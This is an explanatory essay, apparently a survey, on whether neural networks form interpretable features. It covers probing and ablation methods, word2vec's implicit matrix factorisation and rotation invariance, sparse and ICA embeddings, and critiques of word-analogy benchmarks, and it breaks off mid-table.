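# Do word embeddings and hierarchical feature learning show that deep networks form meaningful, interpretable features?

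## What would make a learned feature meaningful?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the layers, then run a training procedure that uses many examples to adjust millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the errors become small. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, researchers have to find out afterwards what the layers compute.

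One popular answer is that a network's layers compute features a person could name. Many writers say that word embeddings, the lists of numbers a program assigns to words based on which words occur near each other, have a direction for gender. Others report single neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves or dog heads. They often explain these neurons by hierarchical feature learning, the idea that early layers detect simple things such as edges and later layers combine them into shapes and objects. How much these reports establish depends on what "meaningful" means, and people have used the word in several ways.

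### Layers, neurons and directions

In a *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain that each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The most common choice at the time was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are also called neurons, though in a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, "neuron" usually means the whole set of units that share those weights.

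Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a photograph gives the first an activation of 3 and the second an activation of 1. The layer's activations then form the vector (3, 1). A direction gives each neuron a weight, such as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product measures how strongly the photograph activates that direction by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. For the direction (1, 0), the dot product is 3, which is the first neuron's activation, so a single neuron is a direction with all its weight on that neuron.

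A layer with hundreds of neurons has infinitely many directions, but the ReLU gives researchers a reason to start with the neurons. It acts on each neuron separately, turning (3, −1) into (3, 0), and rotating the axes first would change what it does. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Some layers have no privileged basis because their outputs pass only through weighted sums. One could rotate all the activations in such a layer, rotate the next layer's weights to match, and get the same outputs from entirely different neurons. A privileged basis makes single neurons a sensible place to look for meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful.

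### A definition and a dispute

Most of this debate relies on a definition from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the inside of image classifiers. It defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning that the network computes one number for each input. A feature is meaningful if it "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", even if the response is noisy or imperfect. The essay's examples of such properties are curves and floppy ears.

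A property is "articulable" if it can be put into words, even if nobody had a word for it beforehand. InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplies most of the essay's examples, contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected such neurons and were at first confused by them, but now think the neurons help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

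"Genuinely" is the harder requirement. A neuron that responds to fur will activate strongly on most pictures of dogs, so someone who looks only at pictures of dogs will mistake it for a dog detector. Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with the object, and that this makes it hard to determine what views people in the field hold.

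They describe those views as divided. One side is the textbook account, usually cited to LeCun and colleagues, in which the first layer typically represents edges, the second typically detects arrangements of edges, the third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect the objects. The hedges are in the original, but others tend to drop them when they retell it. This side also includes a body of papers on apparently meaningful neurons. The other side is a sceptical literature that raises at least three objections. Some papers hold that networks rely mainly or only on texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see. Others find that meaningful features exist but matter less than uninterpretable ones. Still others argue that researchers have misread the neurons they thought they understood.

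Olah and colleagues side with the first camp. By their estimate, they have spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and they believe that the typical neuron, or if not, some other direction, is understandable. They present this claim as deliberately speculative, which seems right, since they did the studying themselves and largely on one network.

### Five claims

Much of the quarrel becomes easier to follow once one separates five things that "the network has a feature for X" can mean.

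- *Presence*: someone can read information about X out of the activations.
- *Selectivity*: a particular neuron or direction responds mainly when X is there.
- *Purity*: it responds to nothing else.
- *Use*: the network's output depends on the feature in the way its name suggests.
- *Coverage*: most of what the network computes consists of such features.

*Zoom In* describes a well-known case in which purity fails, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate items, so the neuron is not responding to something that cats and cars share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Whether it counts as selective for cats depends on how large a share of its strong responses must be to cats.

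A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from BERT, a language model from Google. Using the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction step, a simple classifier could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers deleted that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting the word went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so the prediction step did not need it. However, BERT could see the word in this test, which makes the task easy. With the word hidden, deletion lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, a small effect but perhaps not zero. The result also doesn't rule out use elsewhere in the network, since Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

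The sceptics dispute different claims, so a defender and a critic can both be right about their own evidence. If networks rely on texture, then a supposed object detector is not selective for the object. If uninterpretable features matter more, that weakens the claims about use and coverage but not the claim about selectivity. That the typical neuron is understandable is a claim about coverage, which well-studied curve detectors can't establish, however many there are.

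A later, longer study of curve detectors by members of the *Zoom In* team split the statement "this neuron detects curves" into four claims. *Causality* means that the neuron detects curves and not some other stimulus that accompanies them. *Generality* means that it does so across many radii, colours and textures. *Purity* means that it has no meaningful second function. *Family* means that the curve neurons together span all orientations.

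Purity is the same claim in both lists. Causality is a strict reading of selectivity. It concerns the image's effect on the neuron, whereas use concerns the neuron's effect on the output. Generality goes beyond selectivity, since a neuron that responded only to thick black curves would be selective for curves but still miss most of them. Family concerns a group of neurons and amounts to coverage within one very small domain. None of the four claims is about use, although *Zoom In* offers separate evidence that later neurons take input from the curve detectors in the expected way.

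### What the basic tests can reach

The oldest test is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look at what they have in common. This provides evidence about selectivity, and can refute purity if the inputs fall into unrelated groups. It cannot confirm purity, because the strongest responses are a small fraction of all responses, and the neuron may have a second function that produces only moderate ones. It is also easy to misdescribe what the neuron detects, since many of the top images for one curve detector are clocks. The test needs a control because people are good at finding a common theme in any handful of pictures. If the top images for random directions, or for neurons in an untrained network, look equally coherent to someone who doesn't know which is which, then the coherence is little evidence about the effect of training.

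Probing tests whether a network's activations contain information about a given property. A researcher runs labelled sentences through the network, records the activations, and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from them. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8%. The score is uninformative without something to compare it with. One comparison is the same probe on a network with random weights, because a classifier can decode a good deal of information even from random features.

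Another question concerns the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, using the task of assigning each word one of 45 parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

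| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are indistinguishable on the real task, but the control shows that the second could have got most of its score by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which still uses this control, gives the example of a probe learning that "walk" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control its "selectivity". This use of the word is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron's responses.

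*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because its ideal solution is a lookup table, which makes it a rather unnatural stand-in for language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags drops substantially when the probes use activations from a randomly initialised model. This accuracy therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. A small difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control is still a good reason for suspicion, but a large difference is hard to interpret exactly.

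Even a well-controlled probe can show only that a network's activations contain information, not that the network uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues altered the training data so that a linguistic property never varied and could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting network's activations.

Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening on it. In ablation, researchers remove the feature's activation and observe what happens to the output. Elazar and colleagues did this in BERT by training a linear probe for a property, deleting the directions the probe relied on, and training a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Because deleting any direction may do damage, they also deleted the same number of randomly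 chosen directions as a control.

| Property | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Accuracy before any deletion was about 94%. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, which is a convincing difference. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 87 points, but the procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and random deletion lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the word was masked in BERT's input, accuracy was 4.67% after either deletion. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties that matter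 for word prediction, but their own control gives little support for this. Their broader finding, that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters, is based on six properties.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also casts doubt on the deletion method, comparing it with two more precise ones, mean projection and LEACE. In two of three cases, random deletion did more damage than the original method, but it never did more damage than either replacement. Ablation can also make a feature the network uses look unused, because other parts of the network may compensate for its removal.

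Steering is the reverse intervention. Researchers add to a feature's activation and check whether the output changes as the feature's name predicts. Any sufficiently large push will change the output somehow, so the control is an equally large push along a random direction. Success is evidence that the network can respond to the direction, but weaker evidence that the direction produces the same effect on ordinary inputs, particularly if the push takes the activations far outside their normal range. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a direction can make a language model more or less likely to refuse requests without being the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

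None of these tests measures coverage, because each starts with a neuron or property that someone chose. Belinkov notes this problem for probes, which can find only properties that a researcher has thought of and has labelled data for.

### Interpretable to whom?

Whether a person can interpret a feature is separate from whether the network represents a given property, and either can be true without the other. InceptionV1 contained high-low frequency neurons before anyone had worked out what they responded to. They became interpretable when someone did, with no change to the network. Conversely, the fur neuron can be mistaken for a dog detector, a description that is clear but wrong because the neuron represents fur.

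Barez and colleagues (2026) make this separation in their definitions. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural human description, and only some concepts are interpretable. Their definition of a feature is also stricter than the one in *Zoom In* (2020). A feature's activation must predict the concept and be causally relevant to it, so the definition includes both presence and something close to use. The phrase-start signal in BERT's final activations is a feature by the 2020 definition, and arguably a meaningful one, but it probably isn't a feature by the 2026 definition, at least at that point in the network.

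## What does word2vec learn, and can its dimensions be named?

The programs that produce word embeddings are simple enough for researchers to work out on paper much of what they will learn. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published the best-known one, word2vec, in 2013. It has only two layers of weights and, as Rong explains in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (2014), no nonlinear function between them. A word's embedding is its row of weights in the first layer. Word2vec provides no evidence about hierarchy, because it can't build complex features out of simple ones, but it does test whether training on raw, unlabeled text produces directions that a person can name.

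### From text to vectors

Word2vec rests on the distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea usually credited to the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 work. "Tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup" and "drink", so a program that tracks neighbouring words should give them similar vectors. It will probably do the same for "hot" and "cold", which share many neighbours but have opposite meanings. Textbooks often cite Harris together with J. R. Firth, who wrote that you shall know a word by the company it keeps. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, find that Harris's and Firth's theories of meaning differ in many ways. One covers only linguistic forms, while the other also covers a broader context, which word2vec lacks because it learns only from text.

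Most of the theory about word2vec concerns a version called skip-gram with negative sampling. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. It starts by turning text into pairs of words. In "the cat chased a mouse", with a window of two words on each side, "chased" forms a pair with each of "the", "cat", "a" and "mouse". The first word of a pair is the centre word and the second is its context.

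Word2vec adjusts which word pairs it trains on in two ways. For each centre word, it picks a window size at random, up to a maximum, so near neighbours count for more than distant ones. It also discards most occurrences of very common words. With the usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, note that the program discards these words before it forms the pairs, so the window reaches words that were originally further away. They expect this wider reach to make the resulting similarities more about topic.

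Word2vec gives every word two vectors, one for its role as a centre word and one for its role as a context. Goldberg and Levy suggest this is because a word like "dog" rarely appears near itself, so the pair "dog" and "dog" should get a low score. The score is a dot product, and if "dog" had only one vector, its score with itself could never be negative. After training, researchers usually keep the centre vectors and discard the others.

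The program's task is to tell real pairs from made-up ones. It takes the dot product of a centre vector w and a context vector c, and converts the result into a probability that the pair came from the text:

σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

If the program trained only on real pairs, it could get a nearly perfect score by giving every word the same vector, with a dot product of about 40. Negative sampling prevents this by adding, for each real pair, k pairs that combine the same centre word with a random context. Mikolov and colleagues recommend a k of 5 to 20 for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw the random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times as common as another comes up only about 32 times as often. The loss for one real pair is then

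−log σ(w · c) − Σ log σ(−w · n),

where the sum runs over the context vectors n of the k random words.

Training lowers this loss in small steps. For each pair, the program computes an error, which is the predicted probability minus a label of 1 for a real pair or 0 for a random one. It multiplies the error by the centre vector and a small learning rate, then subtracts the result from the context vector. It updates the centre vector in the same way, using the context vector. Suppose the dot product is 0, so that the predicted probability is 0.5. A real pair then has an error of −0.5, which moves each vector a little towards the other, while a random pair has an error of +0.5, which moves them apart. Over billions of pairs, these updates pull the vectors of words that share many contexts in similar directions.

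That is the usual intuition for why the method works, but Goldberg and Levy call it very hand-wavy. They wrote in early 2014 that "we don't really know" why the procedure produces good word vectors.

### The matrix behind the vectors

Later that year the same two researchers supplied part of an answer. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, ask which dot products would minimise the loss if the program could choose each one freely. The answer depends on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent:

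PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.02. If the words were independent, the pair would have a probability of 0.01, so the pair's PMI is log(0.02/0.01) = log 2, or about 0.69.

The two words form about 200 of every 10,000 real pairs. With k = 1, there are also 10,000 random pairs, and the two words form about 100 of them (ignoring the 3/4 power, as Levy and Goldberg do). The best estimate of the probability that an occurrence of this pair is real is therefore 200/300, or two thirds. The dot product that gives σ = 2/3 is log 2, which is the PMI. With k = 5, there would be 500 random occurrences, and the best dot product would be log(200/500) = −0.92, which is the PMI minus log 5. In general, the best dot product is the PMI minus log k.

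The PMI values form a matrix with a row for each centre word and a column for each context. Word2vec then looks like a method for factorising this matrix, or writing it as the product of two smaller ones, one containing the centre vectors and the other the context vectors. This connects a neural network to a measure that linguists had used for decades.

This result holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions for the program to choose each dot product freely, and in practice they have too few. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs, while two sets of 200-dimensional vectors contain only 4 million numbers. Vectors with d dimensions can reproduce only a matrix of rank d or less, meaning one that is a sum of at most d simple patterns. The program can therefore only approximate the PMI matrix with a low-rank one, and many such approximations exist. Levy and Goldberg show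 that training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones, but they don't show which approximation the program learns.

Their own experiment shows that the gap matters. They trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and measured how far its objective ended up from the theoretical optimum. With k = 1, the deviation was 31.4% at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000. They also applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the best low-rank approximation when all entries count equally, to a version of the PMI matrix with its negative values set to zero. At 100 dimensions, SVD came slightly closer to the optimum than word2vec, with a deviation of 26.1%, but word2vec did better on analogy questions. So getting closer to the PMI matrix does not by itself make the vectors more like word2vec's, or more useful.

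Arora, Li and colleagues, in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016), tried to explain why low-dimensional vectors can approximate PMI. They model text as generated by a hidden topic vector that drifts slowly, and each word is more likely to appear when its own vector points the same way as the topic vector. From this they derive that the PMI of two words is roughly the dot product of their vectors divided by the number of dimensions. The derivation assumes that word vectors are spread about evenly in all directions, and they acknowledge that the error can be as large as the PMI itself. The derivation explains why a good approximation might exist if language worked as the model assumes, but not what training does.

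### A version with an exact solution

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025), Karkada, Simon and colleagues changed word2vec's loss slightly and solved the new problem exactly, instead of looking for an approximate solution to the original loss.

The main change Karkada and colleagues make is to replace each logarithmic curve in the loss with the parabola that matches it near zero. For a real pair with a dot product of 1, the original loss is 0.313 and the parabola gives 0.318. The approximation is poor at a dot product of 4, where the original loss is 0.018 and the parabola gives 0.693. The approximate loss is quadratic in the dot products and therefore quartic (fourth-power) in the vectors. Karkada and colleagues also give each word one vector instead of two, and weight the pairs so that errors on all of them count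 equally.

With these changes the loss becomes, up to a constant, the squared difference between two matrices. One contains the dot products of the word vectors. The other, which they call M*, depends only on how often words occur and co-occur. With their simplest choice of weights, its entries are

M*(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ] / [ ½ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)) ].

For the pair in the earlier example this is 0.01/0.015, or 0.67, compared with a PMI of 0.69. The two values are close for weak associations but differ more for strong ones. If words co-occur 100 times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 4.6 but their M* entry is only 1.96. M* entries always lie between −2 and 2. If two words never occur together, their M* entry is −2, but their PMI is minus infinity, and an ordinary factorisation of the PMI matrix wastes much of its capacity on fitting such pairs.

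The best vectors follow from a standard theorem about eigenvectors. Each eigenvector of M* gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Its contribution to the entry for two words is the product of their scores and its eigenvalue, and the contributions of all the eigenvectors add up to M* exactly. Karkada and colleagues prove that the best d-dimensional embedding keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This requires those d eigenvalues to be at least zero, which is easy to satisfy. In their Wikipedia data, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are at least zero, and the model needs only 200.

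Training also picks up these eigenvectors in order. Suppose the word vectors start out small and already lined up with the eigenvectors. The variance of the embeddings along each eigenvector then grows along an S-shaped curve, from its starting value s² to the eigenvalue λ, and gets halfway at about time

τ = (1/λ) × log(λ/s²).

With a starting variance of 0.0001, a direction with eigenvalue 4 takes log(40,000)/4, or about 2.6 units of time. A direction with eigenvalue 1 takes log(10,000), or about 9.2. When the first is halfway to its final variance of 4, the second has reached only about 0.0014 of its final variance of 1. The model therefore learns one direction almost completely before it makes much progress on a weaker one, much as some deep linear networks do.

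Real training starts from random vectors, which are not lined up with the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues argue that if these vectors start small enough, they line up with the eigenvectors early in training, before they have grown much. Their derivation drops terms that become small and is not a full proof, but they conjecture that it can be made rigorous.

### How close this is to word2vec

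The solution is interesting only if the modifications to the problem are harmless. Karkada and colleagues list four assumptions: the quartic approximation, the equal weighting of pairs, small starting vectors, and training in infinitely small steps on the statistics of the whole text. Using a single set of vectors is a further restriction. They trained their model and word2vec on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, and compared the resulting vectors with vectors computed directly from three matrices.

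| Method | Analogies correct | MEN similarity | WordSim353 similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Quartic approximation | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The similarity scores measure how well the model's ranking of word pairs correlates with a ranking by people. They are nearly the same for the first four methods, so they provide little evidence about which matrix word2vec approximates. The analogy scores differ more between these methods. The learned directions also differ, and word2vec's overlap more with those of the quartic model than with those of the PMI-based one.

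Word2vec doesn't follow the theory exactly. When the researchers made the two main changes to word2vec one at a time, the quartic approximation hardly affected the order in which it learned directions, while the equal weighting produced the clean separation between them. In ordinary word2vec, the directions mix a little during training. The comparison in the table also used one random pair for each real pair, fewer than Mikolov and colleagues recommend, and the recommended way of drawing random words doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. I would still call this a close match for a theory that wasn't fitted to the results.

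### Topics on Wikipedia

The theory identifies the directions that training picks out. To see whether these directions mean anything, Karkada and colleagues took the principal components of the trained embeddings, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, and listed the words closest to each. They describe the first three in both models as biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia.

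| Component of word2vec | Some of the closest words |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank, robinson |
| 2 | government, council, national, established |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface |
| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive, naval, narrative |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker, laid, oak |

This is evidence of selectivity for some components, but it isn't strong. Nobody asked people who hadn't seen the theory to label the lists, or compared the lists with ones for random directions. Labels can also be loose. "Biography" fits the first component, but "English names" would fit just as well, because every word near that component is a name common in English-speaking countries. The words near the eleventh are recognisably about war, except for "narrative". Component 100 has no obvious theme, and Karkada and colleagues say that late components generally lose their interpretability.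 That counts against coverage, since most components of a 200-dimensional embedding are later ones.

More abstract properties don't have a component of their own. For pairs such as "went" and "going", Karkada and colleagues subtracted one vector from the other and looked at which components made up the difference. A handful of the top components accounted for most of it, and many of these related to history or change over time. The rest of the difference behaved like random noise, and larger embeddings had more of this noise. So a direction for tense may exist, but it is a mixture of several components, which someone examining them one at a time would give other names.

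### Why single coordinates have no names

None of these components is a coordinate of the vectors that word2vec saves. A researcher has no reason to expect the words with the highest values in, say, the 17th coordinate to share a theme, because the loss doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

Rotating a whole word2vec embedding doesn't change the loss, because the loss contains the vectors only through their dot products. For example, a centre vector (3, 1) and a context vector (1, 2) have a dot product of 5. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (1.41, 2.83) and (−0.71, 2.12). Every coordinate has changed, but the dot product is −1 + 6, which is still 5. The same is true of any rotation and any pair of vectors. The training steps don't depend on the choice of axes either, since they only add multiples of some vectors to others. Rotating the starting vectors would therefore rotate the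 final ones by the same amount.

Word2vec has no privileged basis, in the sense defined in the previous section. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how much embeddings change between training runs, describes the orientation of the space as random on every run. Column 17 in one run therefore has no particular relation to column 17 in the next. Researchers who compare runs have to use quantities that rotation doesn't affect, such as the angle between two word vectors.

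The loss doesn't fully determine even those angles. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) shows that rotations aren't the only changes that leave the loss the same. Doubling the first coordinate of every centre vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector preserves all the dot products between the two sets, and therefore the loss, but it changes the angles between centre vectors. For example, two centre vectors at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0. After the doubling they are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their similarity is 0.6. Using a single set of vectors, as Karkada and colleagues do, removes this freedom and leaves only rotations and reflections.

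Rotation invariance doesn't rule out meaningful dimensions in embeddings. It means that the saved coordinates are an arbitrary choice of axes. Any pattern the words form rotates with them, so a suitable method can find it in any orientation. Principal component analysis is one such method, but its components have to be perpendicular and are ranked by variance, and there's no reason the properties people have words for should follow either rule.

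### Looking for better axes

To compare sets of axes, researchers needed a test that didn't depend on their own judgment of whether words shared a theme. The most common is word intrusion, which *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced for topic models, an older kind of program that sorts words into topics. A person sees a few words that score highest on one dimension, mixed with an intruder that scores low on it but high on another, and has to pick the intruder. With five or six words in the list, a random guess is right about a fifth or a sixth of the time. If people do much better than that, the top words have something in common that people can recognise.

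Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied the word intrusion test to word vectors in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (2012). Their method factorises co-occurrence data while requiring that no word has a negative value on any dimension and that most values are zero. These constraints break the rotation symmetry, because rotating a vector such as (2, 0) usually produces one with more nonzero values. They also match how people usually explain a word, by listing a few properties it has rather than the thousands it lacks. People found the intruders far more reliably in these dimensions than in those from SVD.

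*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2018) gives a more direct comparison, because it starts from finished word2vec vectors and re-expresses them with a small sparse autoencoder. People picked the right intruder about a quarter of the time for the original word2vec coordinates and about three quarters of the time for the new dimensions. The rotation argument predicts the low score for the original coordinates. Those coordinates also serve as a control, because word2vec's orientation is random and they are in effect random directions. The improvement therefore can't just reflect people's ability to find a theme in anything.

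In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018), Arora and colleagues used sparsity for a different purpose, to separate the meanings of a word such as "tie", which has several meanings but only one vector. They had found that the senses of such a word add together in its vector, so they looked for about 2,000 directions, which they call discourse atoms, such that each word's vector is approximately a sum of at most five. The atoms for "tie" include one near words for clothing, another near words for sports results and another near words for electrical wiring. On a test of picking a word's correct senses from a list that also contained false ones, the method did about as well as graduate students who weren't native English speakers. There are far more atoms than dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and a search limited to one set of perpendicular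 axes would miss most of them.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes without directly requiring sparsity. It first rescales the embedding so that the variance is the same in every direction, which removes the ranking that principal components rely on. It then rotates the embedding until the values along the axes are as statistically independent as possible. This works only if the rescaled cloud of words is not Gaussian, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira report in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) that embeddings meet this condition, with spikes of words that score very high on one axis and near zero on most others. Their axes were easier to interpret than principal components on an automatic intrusion test. That test judges whether a word is out of place by its distance from the others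 in the embedding, so it is weaker evidence than human judgement of whether the words share a meaning.

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intrusion Test* (2024), Musil and Mareček went back to human judges and also gave the word intrusion test to large language models. They conclude that most of the independent components represent semantic features. But the test uses only the highest-scoring words on each axis, so, like looking at a neuron's top images, it can't confirm that an axis represents only one feature.

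## What do word analogies show?

The most famous evidence that word embeddings contain nameable directions comes from vector arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" should give a result near "queen". In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported that each relationship between words has its own offset, which is the difference between the two words' vectors. If the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the offset from "king" to "queen", the four vectors form a parallelogram, and the shared offset is a candidate for a gender direction.

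### The benchmark

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned this idea into a test with 19,544 questions. They listed word pairs that share a relation and combined two pairs to make each question. For example, 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", a program computes biggest − big + small and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only the expected word counts as correct, so even a synonym is marked wrong. The program also excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, a step that the paper mentions in a parenthesis but that turned out to matter a great deal.

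The questions cover 14 relations. Five are "semantic" (two sets of capitals, currencies, American cities and gender) and nine are "syntactic", such as plurals and past tenses. The paper gives scores for the two groups but not for each relation. The first comparison used 320 million words of text and 640 dimensions:

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
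| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| word2vec, predicting a word from its neighbours | 24% | 64% |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

Trained on 6 billion words with 1,000 dimensions, skip-gram reached 66.1% and 65.1%. A random guess from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would almost never be right, so chance cannot explain these scores.

In their paper on negative sampling, Mikolov and colleagues suggest that nonlinear models also favour the linear structure seen in the parallelograms. Their evidence is that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, also improve on the analogy test as the amount of training text grows. If they are right, the parallelograms are not just a side effect of word2vec having no nonlinear layer.

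### The forbidden answers

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained word2vec on Wikipedia and other web text and ran the test with the question words allowed as answers. In 93% of cases, the nearest word was the one the offset was added to, which in the royal example would mean that king − man + woman gives "king". In another 5%, it was the other added word, here "woman".

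Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found a smaller but still large effect in the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles. Accuracy was 74% when the program could not answer with a word from the question and 21% when it could. Linzen acknowledges that a person who understood the task would also avoid repeating a word from the question. But he objects that researchers credit the whole score to the geometry of the vectors, when part of it comes from a rule built into the program.

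The rule against returning question words does more harm when the right answer could be one of them. Researchers and journalists have often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence that embeddings contain sexist stereotypes. With the usual program, Nissim and colleagues got "gynecologist" for "woman" and "nurse" for "she". When they allowed the question words, the answer was "doctor" both times, which the usual program could not have returned however unbiased the vectors were.

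Nissim and colleagues argue that analogies are a poor way to measure bias in embeddings, partly because researchers choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. In the first version of one paper on racial bias, the researchers accidentally asked their question in reverse, but still found an answer that seemed to support their hypothesis by looking further down the list of answers. Nissim and colleagues don't deny that embeddings contain biases, which other methods have found.

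### How much work does the offset do?

Once the program discards the question words, it can often find the right answer by picking the remaining word nearest to the third question word. "Bananas" is probably close to "banana" in any reasonable embedding, even if no single direction represents plurals. Linzen measured this with two simpler methods. One ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of the third word. The other adds the second and third words without subtracting the first.

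| Context window | Full method | Without subtraction | Nearest neighbour only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 words each side | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words each side | 60% | 31% | 24% |

The full method always did better, so the offset contributes something. But the offset accounts for less of the score in the embedding that scored higher. For plurals, with the wider window, choosing the nearest neighbour alone gave the right answer 70% of the time, and moving in the *opposite* direction to the offset still gave it 45% of the time.

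Linzen also reversed the questions. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average. Accuracy was 69% from city to state but only 17% from state to city. That drop is unsurprising, since a state has many cities. The drop for well-known capitals, from 90% to 53%, is harder to explain, because each country in the list has one capital.

### Most relations do badly

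The average score also depends on which relations the test includes. Questions about capitals are easy, and the two sets of them make up 57% of Mikolov and colleagues' semantic questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced test, BATS, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. GloVe, another program that learns embeddings from co-occurrence counts, scored 80.4% on the original benchmark and 28.5% on BATS.

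They also tested vectors that they computed from a PMI matrix by singular value decomposition. These averaged 22.1%, with large differences between relations:

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plurals | student : students | 71% |
| Verb to participle | follow : following | 71% |
| Two-way opposites | up : down | 33% |
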